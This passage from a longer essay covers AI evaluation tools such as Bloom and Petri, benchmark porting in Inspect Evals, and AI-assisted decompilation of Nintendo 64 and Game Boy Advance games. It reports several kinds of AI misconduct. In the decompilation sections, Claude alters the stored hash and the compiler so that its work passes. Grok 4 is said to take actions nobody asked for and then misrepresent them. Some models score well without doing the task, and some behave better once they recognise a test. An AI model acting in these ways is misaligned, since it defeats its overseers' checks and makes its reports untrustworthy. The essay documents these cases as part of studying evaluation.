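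4. *Judgment.* A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appeared, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviors in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each behavior and model, or 19,200 conversations. A person who spent five minutes on each would need 1,600 hours to read them. The evaluations took only a few days to plan, refine and generate. The most hands-on part was running a small sample and checking that it captured the intended behavior.

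Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is for exploring a model more broadly. The researcher writes a *seed*, a short instruction describing a situation to try. An auditor model then acts out the situation with the target model, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge scores the transcript on many kinds of good and bad behavior. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to find a problem and Bloom to measure how common it is.

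Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), published in January, ran 181 seeds with two auditors, which gave 362 transcripts for each target. Models from three companies judged every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them to the user. These models are now about a year old, but work on the tool continues. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that a third version came out in May. This version includes Bloom. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, has taken over Petri's development. Anthropic, which uses Petri to assess its own models, wanted people outside the company to find the results credible.

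### How well the judge agrees with people

A judge model scores the conversations in these systems, so a biased judge can distort thousands of scores at once. To test Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

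An agreement of 0.86 is high, but it comes from only 40 transcripts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The transcripts covered 12 behaviors, with three or four transcripts for each, so agreement on any one behavior could be much higher or lower. The tool's developers provided the human scores. They had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of these two Claude models, which they think partly explains why those models did best.

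Rank correlation also misses a consistent bias. A judge that added two points to every score would keep the transcripts in the same order but turn each 5 into a 7 and raise the elicitation rate. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and the human raters agreed most at the low and high ends. The few large disagreements followed no systematic pattern and came from causes such as heavy jargon and borderline behavior.

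The researchers also tried Bloom on cases where they knew the answer. They instructed models to display one of ten quirks, such as flattery or becoming steadily more peppy, and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom gave clearly higher scores to the instructed model than to the ordinary one for nine quirks. The test appeared to fail for self-promotion, but Bloom had measured the behavior correctly. People had to read the transcripts to discover that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. A quirk that a model displays on instruction is probably easier to detect than one it picked up in training.

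Bloom is less suitable for questions of fact, such as whether a proof is right or a program works, because the judge may be unable to verify the answer. Benchmarks with fixed answers still matter for these questions, and agents now help rewrite existing benchmarks for new frameworks.

### Skewed scenarios and recognizable tests

Scenarios for simulated conversations can be skewed in ways that are hard to see in any single one, even though they have no official answer to get wrong. Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions for a test of bias. GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning ones than any other model. Scores also depended on which agent played the user in the rollout stage. With GPT-5 in that role, a model instructed to be "peppy" scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model, compared with about six points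 higher with other agents.

Two teams could therefore start from the same description and get quite different elicitation rates. Comparisons between models may be more consistent. In a test of whether models favor their own work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of four Claude models in nearly every setting, though the order of the other three changed considerably with the evaluator's reasoning effort.

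A more serious problem is that the target may realize it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic tried two remedies in Petri 2.0. A classifier model checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Staff also revised the existing seeds by hand, adding concrete names and background and making opportunities for misbehavior less obvious.

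For Claude models, the median reduction in how often targets mentioned being tested was 21.7% with the manually rewritten seeds alone, 37.2% with the automatic classifier alone, and 47.3% with both. Anthropic measured only cases in which the model said in its reasoning that it was in a test. It expects unspoken recognition to fall as well but has no concrete evidence of how much.

The changes also made some tests easier to pass by accident. Several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the temptation, which now came later and among more mundane material. A low score could mean that a model resisted the temptation or that it never noticed it. Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that makes tests more realistic by using the instructions and surrounding software of a real deployment.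 Somebody still has to check that the target noticed the opportunity, although a judge model could probably do much of that if instructed to.

### Choosing what to measure

Choosing which behavior to evaluate is the task these tools most clearly leave to people, and some of the difficulty appears only after the results are in. When Gupta and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason, it favored its own work less often because it identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry, not because it became more willing to pick other options. Declining is admirable if the evaluation is about honesty, but not much use to someone who needs a model to pick the best of five essays. Reading more transcripts would not settle whether the evaluation should measure honesty or usefulness as a judge.

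Anthropic invited outsiders to submit seeds for Petri through GitHub and called such contributions one of the most valuable extensions of the work. A seed is small, and writing one requires little knowledge of Petri's code, so it meets most of the conditions for a good volunteer task. METR paid $20 for similar task ideas, while building and testing a task could earn 150 times as much. A volunteer with a good idea no longer needs the skill or weeks of free time to build the evaluation.

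There is no quick way to check a seed, though. Anthropic advises seed writers to brainstorm widely, try their drafts on a few models, read the transcripts and revise. A maintainer then has to decide whether the scenario measures anything that the existing ones do not. Anthropic added 70 new seeds in version 2.0 but did not say whether outsiders contributed any of them.

The tools also need fewer ideas than the older projects did. BIG-bench had 450 authors for 204 tasks. Bloom had eight authors and produced four evaluations in a few days, and each description of a behavior was enough for hundreds of conversations. BIG-bench covered far more subjects, which makes the comparison unfair, but it suggests that choosing behaviors will occupy many fewer people than writing items did. Models can also propose behaviors to study, and agents that search for hidden flaws already find some that nobody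 had thought to measure.

### Who found the failures in Humanity's First Exam

Noticing a model's mistakes might seem a better job for a crowd, since more than a billion people use these systems and a person doesn't need a degree to see that a model has miscounted some coffee mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from this kind of failure. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in groups of four variations on a theme. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

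The public did contribute, mostly without knowing it. The researchers, who work at Google, began with widely shared posts on X and Reddit that showed models making elementary mistakes. They added material from public lists of failures and elementary-level exams to make a pilot set of 500 questions, and sorted the results into 23 narrow skills. Then they wrote new questions. For a question to qualify, at least one of five models had to fail it at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain, easy for people to solve, and embarrassing for a model to get wrong. The groups of four started from the first 321 questions that qualified.

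Members of the public had found many of the kinds of failure behind the exam, while Google's researchers found the particular failures by running their own questions on models. The exam is evidence that casual users notice useful things, but not that volunteers now search for failures in an organized way. The people who posted on Reddit had not joined a project and did not have to show that their examples were reliable.

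The results also suggest that finding failures by hand will be slow. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. If a volunteer tries a new question four times on a model that is right 97% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 11%. Ordinary questions would probably produce fewer errors, because the exam's questions were derived from ones that a model had already answered incorrectly.

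The top models' errors are concentrated in certain questions, which helps people who are looking for them. To pass a group, a model had to answer all four variations correctly on all four attempts. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only 61% of the groups, but the top five averaged 85.8%. Someone who finds a question that a model tends to get wrong can reproduce the failure and often guess where to look for more. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

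Model failures on plain text are becoming rare. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions. Its team used to claim that people without special knowledge outscored every model, but has since crossed out the claim. The human average was 83.7%, from only nine participants.

An agent can write questions and run them on five models much faster than a person can. Checking that each apparent failure is real takes longer. As models improve, a growing share of the questions they "fail" will have mistakes in the official answer, for the same reason that faulty physics questions accumulated in Humanity's Last Exam. But almost anybody can check the answer to an everyday question, such as how many mugs are in a picture. Beginners can therefore still check failures on these questions, at least while models remain unreliable at the same visual tasks.

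Google is running a public contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, to collect everyday questions that current models get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The contest runs until December 15 and offers $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise but no cash. Winning entries may shape future versions of Humanity's First Exam. The entries should help show whether people who merely notice odd mistakes can still compete with people who use agents to search for them.

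## Porting published benchmarks into the Inspect Evals library

Porting a benchmark involves fewer decisions than designing one, because other people have already chosen what to measure and written the items. They have also published scores for the rewritten code to match, so porting looks like an ideal task for volunteers and coding agents.

Inspect Evals is a free library made up largely of ported benchmarks. It runs on Inspect AI, a framework for testing language models that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire complained that many organizations were privately writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code without peer review. AISI built the library with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research center, and Arcadia Impact, a London organization that now maintains it under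 contract. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the project began in May 2024 as a small set of examples. It officially launched that November and had more than 120 evaluations by May 2026.

### The volunteer cohorts

Volunteers did much of the early work. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Arcadia organized some of them into five-week cohorts, each with one technical project manager and five to ten engineers. The cohorts were meant to keep up with new benchmarks and to teach people how to build evaluations.

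After a week of onboarding, each volunteer wrote a plan for what the port would cover, how it would score answers and how to verify it. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding began. They also reviewed the draft code, and pairs of volunteers ran each other's ports on part of the data. The final submission included a report of the scores.

This is far more supervision than people marking craters got in Clickworkers. In the earlier cost formula, both training (*s*) and checking (*v*) were high. AISI paid for the library's development and maintenance, and the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the cohorts. Arcadia also posted on GitHub a list of benchmarks it wanted, and helped anyone outside the cohorts who took one on.

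Volunteering sometimes led to a job. Matt Fisher, a software engineer with 20 years' experience, began as a volunteer in July 2024 and became the project's main senior engineer, on a paid contract, in January 2025.

### The steps of a port

*Porting scBench to inspect_evals* (Amanfu, 2026) describes one port in detail. scBench tests whether agents can analyze data on gene activity in individual cells. Each task has a data file and an instruction, such as to filter out low-quality cells. The agent writes its answer to a file, and a program compares it with the reference answer. Only 30 of the benchmark's 394 tasks are public, so Amanfu ported those.

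Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* tells contributors to start a port with the benchmark's paper and work out what the benchmark measures, how it words its prompts and scores answers, which results the paper reports, and what score random guessing would get. It also tells them to keep a log of their design decisions.

Amanfu then moved the data files from a company's servers to the public site Hugging Face and reconciled inconsistent labels, such as "dimension_reduction" and "dimensionality_reduction". Some files had a standard format's file extension but a different structure inside, so most models got a confusing error when they first tried to open them. Amanfu confirmed that these files matched the originals and left them unchanged, because noticing the mismatch is part of the task.

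Amanfu then rebuilt five kinds of scoring program. Most of the work was routine, but the new programs had to treat odd answers exactly as the old ones did, for example when an agent wrote a number as text or a gene's name in lowercase. Unit tests, which run one piece of code on inputs with known results, are well suited to checking this. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* also recommends a "gold solver", a simple program that submits the official answers to check that the scoring works.

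The last steps are to recreate the conditions in which the model works, run the port, and compare its scores with those of the original benchmark. Automatic tests can check part of nearly every step, but each step also requires some judgment.

| Step | What a test can check | What takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a benchmark | Whether the library already has it | Whether it is credible and worth having |
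| Load the data | The number of items, and whether files match the originals | Whether an oddity is a mistake or part of the task |
| Write the prompts | Whether the wording matches the original | What the original wording was, if nobody published it |
| Score the answers | Whether known answers get the right marks | Whether a judge model, if there is one, agrees with people |
| Run the port | Whether a few items run from start to finish | Whether a failure is the model's fault or the port's |
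| Compare the scores | How large the difference is | What caused it |

### When the scores do not match

The scBench paper reports results for all 394 tasks, but only 30 are public, so Amanfu could not compare the port directly with the published scores. Amanfu ran the 30 public tasks in both the original setup and Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 15 (50%) in the original setup and nine (30%) in Inspect, although the tasks and reference answers were the same.

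The difference came from the test conditions. Amanfu's first version restarted Python at every step, so the model lost any data it had loaded in the previous one. It also stopped the model after 100 messages, while the original allowed 100 steps, or about 200 messages. Inspect cut off long outputs much sooner, too. In other ways the port was too easy, because its first prompt, unlike the original's, mentioned bioinformatics and listed useful software. Amanfu also tried accepting answers that the model had left in the chat instead of the required file. This raised pass rates by about ten percent, but Amanfu dropped the idea because the original would have scored those answers as zero.

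Scores moved closer to the original benchmark's once Amanfu ran the original agent program inside Inspect, but the Inspect Evals page for the port, *scBench*, lists a score of 30% for Sonnet 4.5.

Unit tests of the scoring would not have caught these problems, because the scoring was correct. Amanfu also wrote a test that compares the port's prompts, tools and resource limits with the original's. A test like that misses differences in any important setting its author didn't think to include.

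Abbas and colleagues expected ports to match reference results to within 5%. If that means five percentage points, a perfect port of a small benchmark could easily fail, because a model does not give the same answers every time. Suppose the result on a single task has an average variance of σ² from run to run. If both setups run the same *n* tasks *k* times, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

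**√(2σ²/*nk*)**

Amanfu estimated σ² at about 0.093 for Claude Haiku, a smaller model. With 30 tasks and one run of each setup, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 7.9 points. A 20-point difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a perfect port would still miss the five-point limit about 53% of the time. With six runs of each setup, as Amanfu recommends, that falls to about 12%.

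Extra runs cost money, and volunteers often could not afford even one full run. Many used a random subset, spending at most $100 or covering 10% to 20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise and can miss rare but important cases. They also found that scores often failed to match because a paper had left out details such as the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. A mismatch gave reviewers a reason to investigate but did not show whether the port was wrong.

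### What the quality checks cost

Volunteers wrote many of the ports, but paid staff had to review them. In autumn 2025, Arcadia told AISI that it needed the equivalent of three full-time staff to run the library, up from 1.5. Budget limits and a new tax requirement reduced the team to 1.2 instead. According to Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a successful request to donors for $50,000 in bridge funding, the smaller team had at most two-thirds of the engineering time it needed just to answer most bug reports and code submissions promptly.

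Arcadia put the total value of its work up to then at about £110,000, or about £1,200 for each of the roughly 90 evaluations in the library at the time. The per-evaluation figure is rough because it includes general maintenance and some related work but leaves out the volunteers' time.

The reviews also missed problems. Eight staff members at AISI and its American counterpart sent detailed feedback in September 2025. Arcadia reported that users did not trust some ports and ran their own checks, which duplicated effort. Some evaluations crashed, and others failed silently because a tool was badly configured or a model had found a way to score well without doing the task.

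Under the earlier cost formula, a task is finished once the checker accepts it, but a port can break later. When a widely used piece of Hugging Face software moved to version 4.0.0, some evaluations stopped working entirely. Abbas and colleagues also had to repeat manual tests whenever somebody updated a port. Each port a volunteer donated therefore added to the maintainers' future work, even if the volunteer never came back.

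### Why the library stopped taking code

On May 8, 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Contributors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it, and the library lists the evaluation in a public register. Existing evaluations stay in the library.

The first of the project's two reasons is dependency conflicts. Evaluations rely on other people's software, and their results are reproducible only if the versions stay fixed. If one evaluation needs version 3 of a program and another needs version 4, a single package cannot easily contain both. Each new evaluation can conflict with any existing one, so the problem grows faster than the library. In the register, users install each evaluation separately, so updating one cannot break another.

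The second reason is the burden of quality checks. Users wanted reliable evaluations, and the project's maintainers knew of no easy way to guarantee reliability without a thorough review. Reviewing every submission this way created too much work for contributors and could not keep up with the library's growth. Helm, a tool for installing software on servers, had moved from a single shared collection to a register after similar problems.

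Inspect Evals does not say that AI replaced its volunteers, and neither of its reasons depends on AI. Large numbers of agent-written submissions could have added to the reviewers' workload, but the project does not mention this.

The old review process already used agents. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required each new submission to include a review of its code, a report on its validity, and an analysis of the logs from each model tested. The checklist recommends having agents prepare these documents and advises against doing it all by hand because of the work involved. A human maintainer then read the code before accepting it. Even with that help, the project decided it could not review every new evaluation this way.

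### The checks on a new entry

Every submission to the register first goes through simple automatic checks. These confirm that the file has the right format, the code is in a public GitHub repository, the entry identifies one exact version of the code, and its name is not already taken. One submission can add at most ten evaluations. Nobody can override these checks, so a contributor who fails one has to fix the problem.

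Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then reviews new entries and significant changes. It looks for four kinds of problem:

- The evaluation's main function is missing or has a different name from the one in the entry.
- The code does not set up a task with both a dataset and a scorer.
- The title or description does not match what the code does.
- The code is a security risk, for example because it steals passwords or mines cryptocurrency.

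Claude also warns of existing evaluations with similar names, but these warnings do not block an entry. If Claude finds one of the four problems, the contributor can fix the problem and run the review again, or a maintainer can waive the block. Contributors who think Claude has made a mistake can comment "/appeal" to notify the maintainers.

Neither set of checks compares the port's scores with published results. The scBench port would probably have passed even while it was losing the model's data between steps, because it had a dataset, a scorer and an accurate description. The library's guidelines on validity and scoring are now optional. The project plans to show users how well each evaluation follows them, and may later set a minimum standard.

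The register therefore leaves more of the checking to users, who were already complaining about it in 2025. If ten teams each spend two hours checking the same port, that is 20 hours of work, much of which a single careful review might have saved. But the maintainers no longer spend much time on benchmarks that nobody uses.

### Ports written by agents

Generality Labs maintains a template for people building evaluations for the register. It includes instructions that guide a coding agent through the whole process and a version of the library's old quality checklist that an agent can apply. The template's automatic checks cover things such as code style, but by default they do not run the evaluation's own tests, which the author is expected to run.

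Inspect Evals also has instructions for agents, in its *AGENTS.md*. An agent bringing an existing evaluation up to standard should rate its confidence that it understands each item on the checklist. If its confidence is high, it should make the fix; if medium, it should try and record its doubts in a file for the user; if low, it should leave the item alone and write down its questions. Another set of instructions has an agent scan logs for cheating, missing software and correct answers in the wrong format. These instructions warn that scanning is faster than reading the logs by hand but may miss subtler problems.

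In the post *fit testing ai benchmarking*, a former iPhone software engineer named Declan describes how he used Claude Code in early 2026 to add a benchmark on moral reasoning under uncertainty. The work took less than three weeks, including review, even though he was used to a different programming language. The agent may have made it easier for him to contribute, but he was an experienced engineer, and one success is weak evidence about how often such ports go wrong.

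The project's guides give no error rate for agent-written ports. To measure one, somebody would have to run a sample of ports and their originals several times on the same tasks and count the tasks where the results clearly differ. Amanfu made a comparison of this kind on 13 scBench tasks and found several disagreements, but does not say whether an agent wrote any of the code.

Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* says that, in the maintainers' experience, coding agents currently do best when paired with a person. It does not predict that this will stay true.

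### What contributors still do

Volunteers can still fix and update the library's existing evaluations. They have to add tests for significant changes, run the evaluation on a few items and change its version number if the results might differ. The guide encourages them to use agents, but a person must review and test all AI-written code before submitting it. The maintainers are happy to accept good code from an AI but do not want to talk to one posing as a person, so contributors must write their own replies to human reviewers.

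Agents can do much of this work too. *AGENTS.md* includes instructions for finding the cause of a failed test, fixing it and submitting the change.

People who register an evaluation are responsible for maintaining it. This includes keeping its code running as other software changes, which Arcadia's paid staff used to do. Users get the exact version named in the register, so a repair does not reach them until somebody updates the entry, which triggers another review by Claude.

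Neither the guide nor the explanation of the register mentions the volunteer cohorts. A cohort could still write ports and host them elsewhere, but its members might learn less. Anthony Duong, who contributed six changes under the old system, said the maintainers' reviews had good suggestions that helped him learn. Under the register, nobody has to review a new port in that much detail.

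## Rebuilding the source code of old video games

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games must write code that reproduces the original game byte for byte. This test is stricter than the one for a ported benchmark, which only has to come close to its published scores and can miss them by chance even if the port is perfect. A computer can check the match without human help, which makes the work unusually well suited to agents.

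### Matching the original bytes

Programmers write many games in C, a language that people can read. A program called a compiler then turns the C into the machine code that the console runs, discarding the comments and most of the names. Decompilation means working out readable source code from the machine code.

In *matching decompilation*, a contributor takes one *function*, a piece of the program that usually does a single job, and writes C code for it. The code matches only if the original compiler turns it into the same instructions as in the game, in the same order. Chris Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, gives an example from *Snowboard Kids 2*, a 1999 racing game. Eleven machine instructions became a few lines of C that pass a number to another function, first raising it to four if it is lower.

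Contributors also need the compiler that the game's developers used, and release dates can narrow the search. In gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, a hobbyist is rebuilding *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, a Game Boy Advance game from July 2001. The date ruled out two popular compilers that came out later.

Once a project has the compiler, a newcomer needs almost no setup. On the website decomp.me, contributors post single functions as "scratches" that anybody can edit. According to decomp.me's *Frequently Asked Questions*, saving changes to someone else's scratch creates a copy, and if the copy matches or comes closer, the original page displays a banner about it. The tools also show how close an attempt is, from 0% to 100%, so *v*, the cost of checking an attempt in the earlier formula, is almost zero.

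The functions call each other and share data structures, so each match makes others easier. Somebody first has to divide the game into functions correctly. One tool found 93 functions in *Klonoa*, but the project eventually counted 663. If a function starts at the wrong address, no normal C code can match it, and an agent assigned to it will fail or cheat.

### Code that matches but explains nothing

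The bytes can match even if nobody understands the code. In Lewis's example, the C was correct, but he still did not know why the number had to be at least four. Names don't affect the machine code, so a function that plays a sound could be called "update_score" and still match. A contributor could even get a perfect match by pasting the original machine instructions into the C file, without working out what they do. Lewis therefore also wants code that a programmer of the time could plausibly have written.

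Scores below 100% are less reliable. Hobbyists use a program called a permuter, which makes small random changes to the C code and keeps those that bring it closer to a match. Sometimes it deletes a step that the original game needs, and the score rises because the remaining instructions line up better, even though the code is now further from the original. In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* (February 2026), Lewis describes giving Claude a permuter and later taking it away because Claude kept building on these changes.

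Agents also tampered with the checker. Lewis's project compares the rebuilt game's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, with the original's. When Claude could not match one function, it changed the stored hash to fit its own version. Lewis had to undo all the work after that point, and he now blocks changes to the hash. In the *Klonoa* project, Claude modified the compiler. The project's founder at first thought this was justified because such an early game might have used an unknown compiler version, but people with more decompilation experience quickly rejected the idea. The automatic check passed in both cases, so a person had to spot the problem.

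### Leaving Claude to work alone

Lewis began work on *Snowboard Kids 2* in September 2024. He created the project's public repository on September 28, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. A year later, he was trying each function himself first and using an agent, either Claude or OpenAI's Codex, only when he got stuck. This was partly because he found solving a function more satisfying than watching an agent do it.

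The agents were good at recognizing patterns. Claude might identify a routine for processing audio in 2,000 lines of code that looked like noise to Lewis. But the agents made mistakes in simple arithmetic, broke the rules of the 1989 version of C that the game required, and had trouble with complicated branching. Lewis concluded in 2025 that relying on an agent alone "won't get you far".

By early December 2025, Lewis had changed his mind. His *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* describes a script that picks the remaining function most likely to be easy, judged mainly by its length and number of branches, and hands it to Claude. If Claude finds a match, it adds the code to the project. If it makes no progress after about ten attempts, it is supposed to record the function as too difficult and stop. The script then starts Claude on the next function.

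Lewis could leave this running for more than eight hours, and in three weeks he made more progress than in the previous three months. In a note with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) used the project's progress chart to show how the pace changed. The matched share of the game rose from 20% to 25% between September 3 and November 17, and then to 45% by December 2. The daily gain was twenty times as high in the last 15 days as in the 75 days before.

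Some of the gain came from a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, which in a small test matched five of seven functions that the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 had failed to match. Claude was also doing the easiest functions first, so the pace was bound to drop. But Lewis attributed much of the improvement to removing himself from the process. He still considered Claude less capable than a person at decompiling, but this hardly mattered, because failed attempts used only computing power and nobody had to read them. He expected computing power to limit future projects more than human attention would.

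### The last quarter of the game

Lewis estimated in December that Claude could match about 79% of the functions. Progress slowed sharply at 58% of the game's code, when only hard functions remained. He then wrote a tool that looked for functions resembling ones the project had already matched, so that Claude could use the matched ones as examples. This took the project to about 75% before it stalled again in early January, with 157 functions left. By mid-February 124 remained, and Lewis thought the stall might be permanent.

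Claude mostly gave up on functions of over 1,000 instructions. It also had trouble with graphics code and with vector and matrix maths. Lewis and Claude had failed for months to match an inverse square root function of only 86 instructions. Extra attempts helped only occasionally. One function took 87 attempts, but 85% of successes took 28 or fewer. gambiconf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* presents a benchmark of 60 functions from two real projects, on which an automated system built on language models reached a similar level, matching 74%.

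The stall lasted only a few months. Lewis announced in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that every function had a match. The project had taken 596 days, which puts its completion in mid-May 2026. Codex, running a newer model, was the most effective agent on the last ten functions, but people also worked on them. Lewis thanked four members of a Nintendo 64 decompilation group on the chat service Discord, who had answered questions, explained tools and matched functions themselves. He wrote that the community had been more important than any model. He doesn't say who matched which of the last functions, so his judgment is hard to check, but he had watched the community and the models work for almost two years.

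### Names, documentation and hidden features

Much work remained after the project reached 100%. Many functions still had automatically generated names, the data structures needed tidying, and most graphics and sound files were still undeciphered blocks of data. Some of the C code also contained machine instructions that forced the compiler to produce the right bytes. The project's introductory page listed good tasks for newcomers.

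Lewis had predicted this in December, writing that future projects would probably spend more time cleaning up and documenting the models' code than writing code from scratch. Agents can do much of this new work too, so it may not be the role shift it looks like. Lewis had Claude tidy the code one function at a time and found it reasonably good at this. He often used GLM, a cheaper model, for routine cleanup and documentation. The cleaner code then gave the agents better examples, which helped them match more functions.

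During cleanup, the checker catches most accidental damage immediately, because an edit meant to change only the style of the code should still compile to the same bytes, but it doesn't catch misleading names. To check names, the *Klonoa* project lets Claude play the game through a scripted emulator and watch how values in memory change. At first Claude mistook the hero's death for reaching a new area, because the screen went black both times. After the project's owner taught it to play, Claude gave meaningful names to parts of the data that tracks the state of the game.

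Documenting a game's code can also uncover hidden features. While documenting the cheat-code system in *Snowboard Kids 2*, Lewis found a code that nobody had known about. In *Klonoa*, Claude found a hidden minigame on the screen for deleting saved data, which players had missed for 25 years. The owner thought Claude had made it up until a check showed that it was real. Here an agent did the searching, which might seem a natural job for volunteers, and a person confirmed the result.

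People still wrote better code than Claude in at least one respect. A volunteer, testyourmine, wanted to help with *Klonoa* but disliked the project's structure and messy code, so began a separate version. The *Klonoa* founder imported most of testyourmine's functions, partly as a standard for Claude to follow. Writing code that sets such a standard is useful work for an expert, but few beginners could do it.

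### One match in twenty needed an expert

In August 2026, Lewis reported in *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* that he had finished decompiling the first *Snowboard Kids* in about a seventh of the time the sequel took. AI was only part of the reason. Lewis also had nearly two years of experience by then, although this game used a different compiler.

Experts intervened in about 4.8% of the changes that added matches. That figure probably understates their share of the human effort, since these were the functions on which the agents needed help. Lewis named three people whose work he said no amount of AI could have replaced. He had thanked the same three in May, so at least a few skilled volunteers stayed on after agents took over most of the matching.

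He also thanked three people for lending him *tokens*, meaning part of their allowance for using AI models. This new way of contributing requires a subscription but no knowledge of C. Neither role is much like matching a short function in an evening. Agents took the easiest tasks and left fewer, harder ones, a pattern that Autor and Thompson, in their account of expertise, associate with fewer people in a job.

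The largest projects need far more computing. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes spending part of three months using agents to decompile a popular first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that 83% of its functions match. Heumann thanks three helpers by name and other community members, so even this project involved several people.

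### Why decomp.dev closed its index

Lewis's progress chart came from decomp.dev, a site that tracked hundreds of decompilation projects and showed the percentage of each game that contributors had matched. Luke Street, a hobbyist known as "encounter", created it in 2024 and ran it alone. On October 15, 2026, Street announced that the site was "sunsetting" because people were using AI in ways that had broken the decompilation community.

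One complaint was about forks, which are separate copies of a project that anyone can make and develop independently because the original code is public. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* reports that people were forking unfinished projects and completing them with AI, even against the founders' wishes. Street called these forks hostile because their makers put little or no effort into helping the original projects.

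Only some of the founders objected to AI. In VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Street says that some projects avoid it for legal or ethical reasons, while others use it but don't want outsiders to submit code without checking its quality, a complaint also common elsewhere in open-source software. Anyone who forks a project can ignore its policy on AI.

Street also objected to rushed ports of games to modern computers. With AI and existing tools, almost anyone can now make a basic port, which is much easier than decompiling the game. Some people were racing to release barely working ports from decompilations they had not contributed to. The original contributors spend years on the research while others get the attention. Street also complained that YouTubers and Reddit users had begun to call any PC port a "decomp", although the hobby's main purpose was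 to understand how games work.

Other developers had made similar complaints. A week before the announcement, Yarwood (2026) reported the objections of a developer decompiling *Beetle Adventure Racing* in *It's Insulting & Hurtful*. VGC quotes DarioSamo, a developer who worked on a PC port of *Banjo-Kazooie*, calling AI-generated ports a race to the bottom. But DarioSamo had helped Lewis with a PC version of *Snowboard Kids 2*, so he was apparently willing to work with someone who used agents heavily.

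Street did not blame AI itself. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, Street thought the models of early 2026 still needed a lot of human correction, especially when they produced matching code that no game developer would have written. Newer models followed instructions better and wrote more natural code. Street wrote that AI could speed up decompilation significantly with good guidance, human contributions and code review. Street therefore did not want to ban AI-assisted projects, and had neither the energy nor the desire to impose a definition of good decompilation on everyone.

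### When a volunteer's effort no longer matters

The site had used its progress meter to motivate people. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes Street as explaining that watching the number rise was fun when every fraction of a percent took real human effort. Now people were using up tokens just to raise it, and decompilation had become a "hollow numbers game".

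Suppose a game has 3,000 functions and a volunteer spends an evening matching one of them, which raises the project's progress meter by about 0.03 percentage points. In 2024, that function might have stayed unmatched for months without the volunteer. If an agent would otherwise match it overnight, the volunteer has brought the end of the project forward by a few hours at most, even though the puzzle is just as interesting and the meter moves just as far.

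How much this matters depends on why a person volunteers. People who enjoy the puzzle can carry on, just as people do crosswords that others have already solved. Those who mainly want the finished game benefit from faster progress. Lewis started his project because he wanted a modern version of *Snowboard Kids 2*, and the agents brought that closer. The people who lose out are mostly those who liked being needed or wanted credit for finishing something difficult.

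Lewis also chose which functions his agents tried, and he could keep the interesting ones for himself. He didn't need the last functions to make his modern version, but finished them because he found that more interesting. A volunteer in somebody else's project has less say over which functions go to agents. Banning AI inside a project would protect the pleasure of working with other people, but an outsider could still finish a fork first, much as a company finished a mathematics project that volunteers were working on.

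### Decompilation after the announcement

Koebler's headline about a community shutting down is an overstatement, since even the site has closed only in part. Rétrologie reports that Street disabled the main index and stopped adding projects, but still tracks the existing ones and keeps their pages and histories online. Contributors never needed the index to match a function, since they can share code on GitHub, trade scratches on decomp.me and ask for help on Discord.

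Street acknowledged that the recent attention had also brought in sincere contributors. Some newcomers still want to learn the basics. In June 2026, a hobbyist posting as jackpriceburns in *Show HN* launched Decomp Academy, a free set of interactive lessons in matching code by hand. The hobbyist had started decompiling *Star Fox Adventures* with no decompiling experience and almost no experience of C. The *Klonoa* founder has added lessons for Game Boy Advance games, and sees this knowledge as protection against depending on code that nobody understands.

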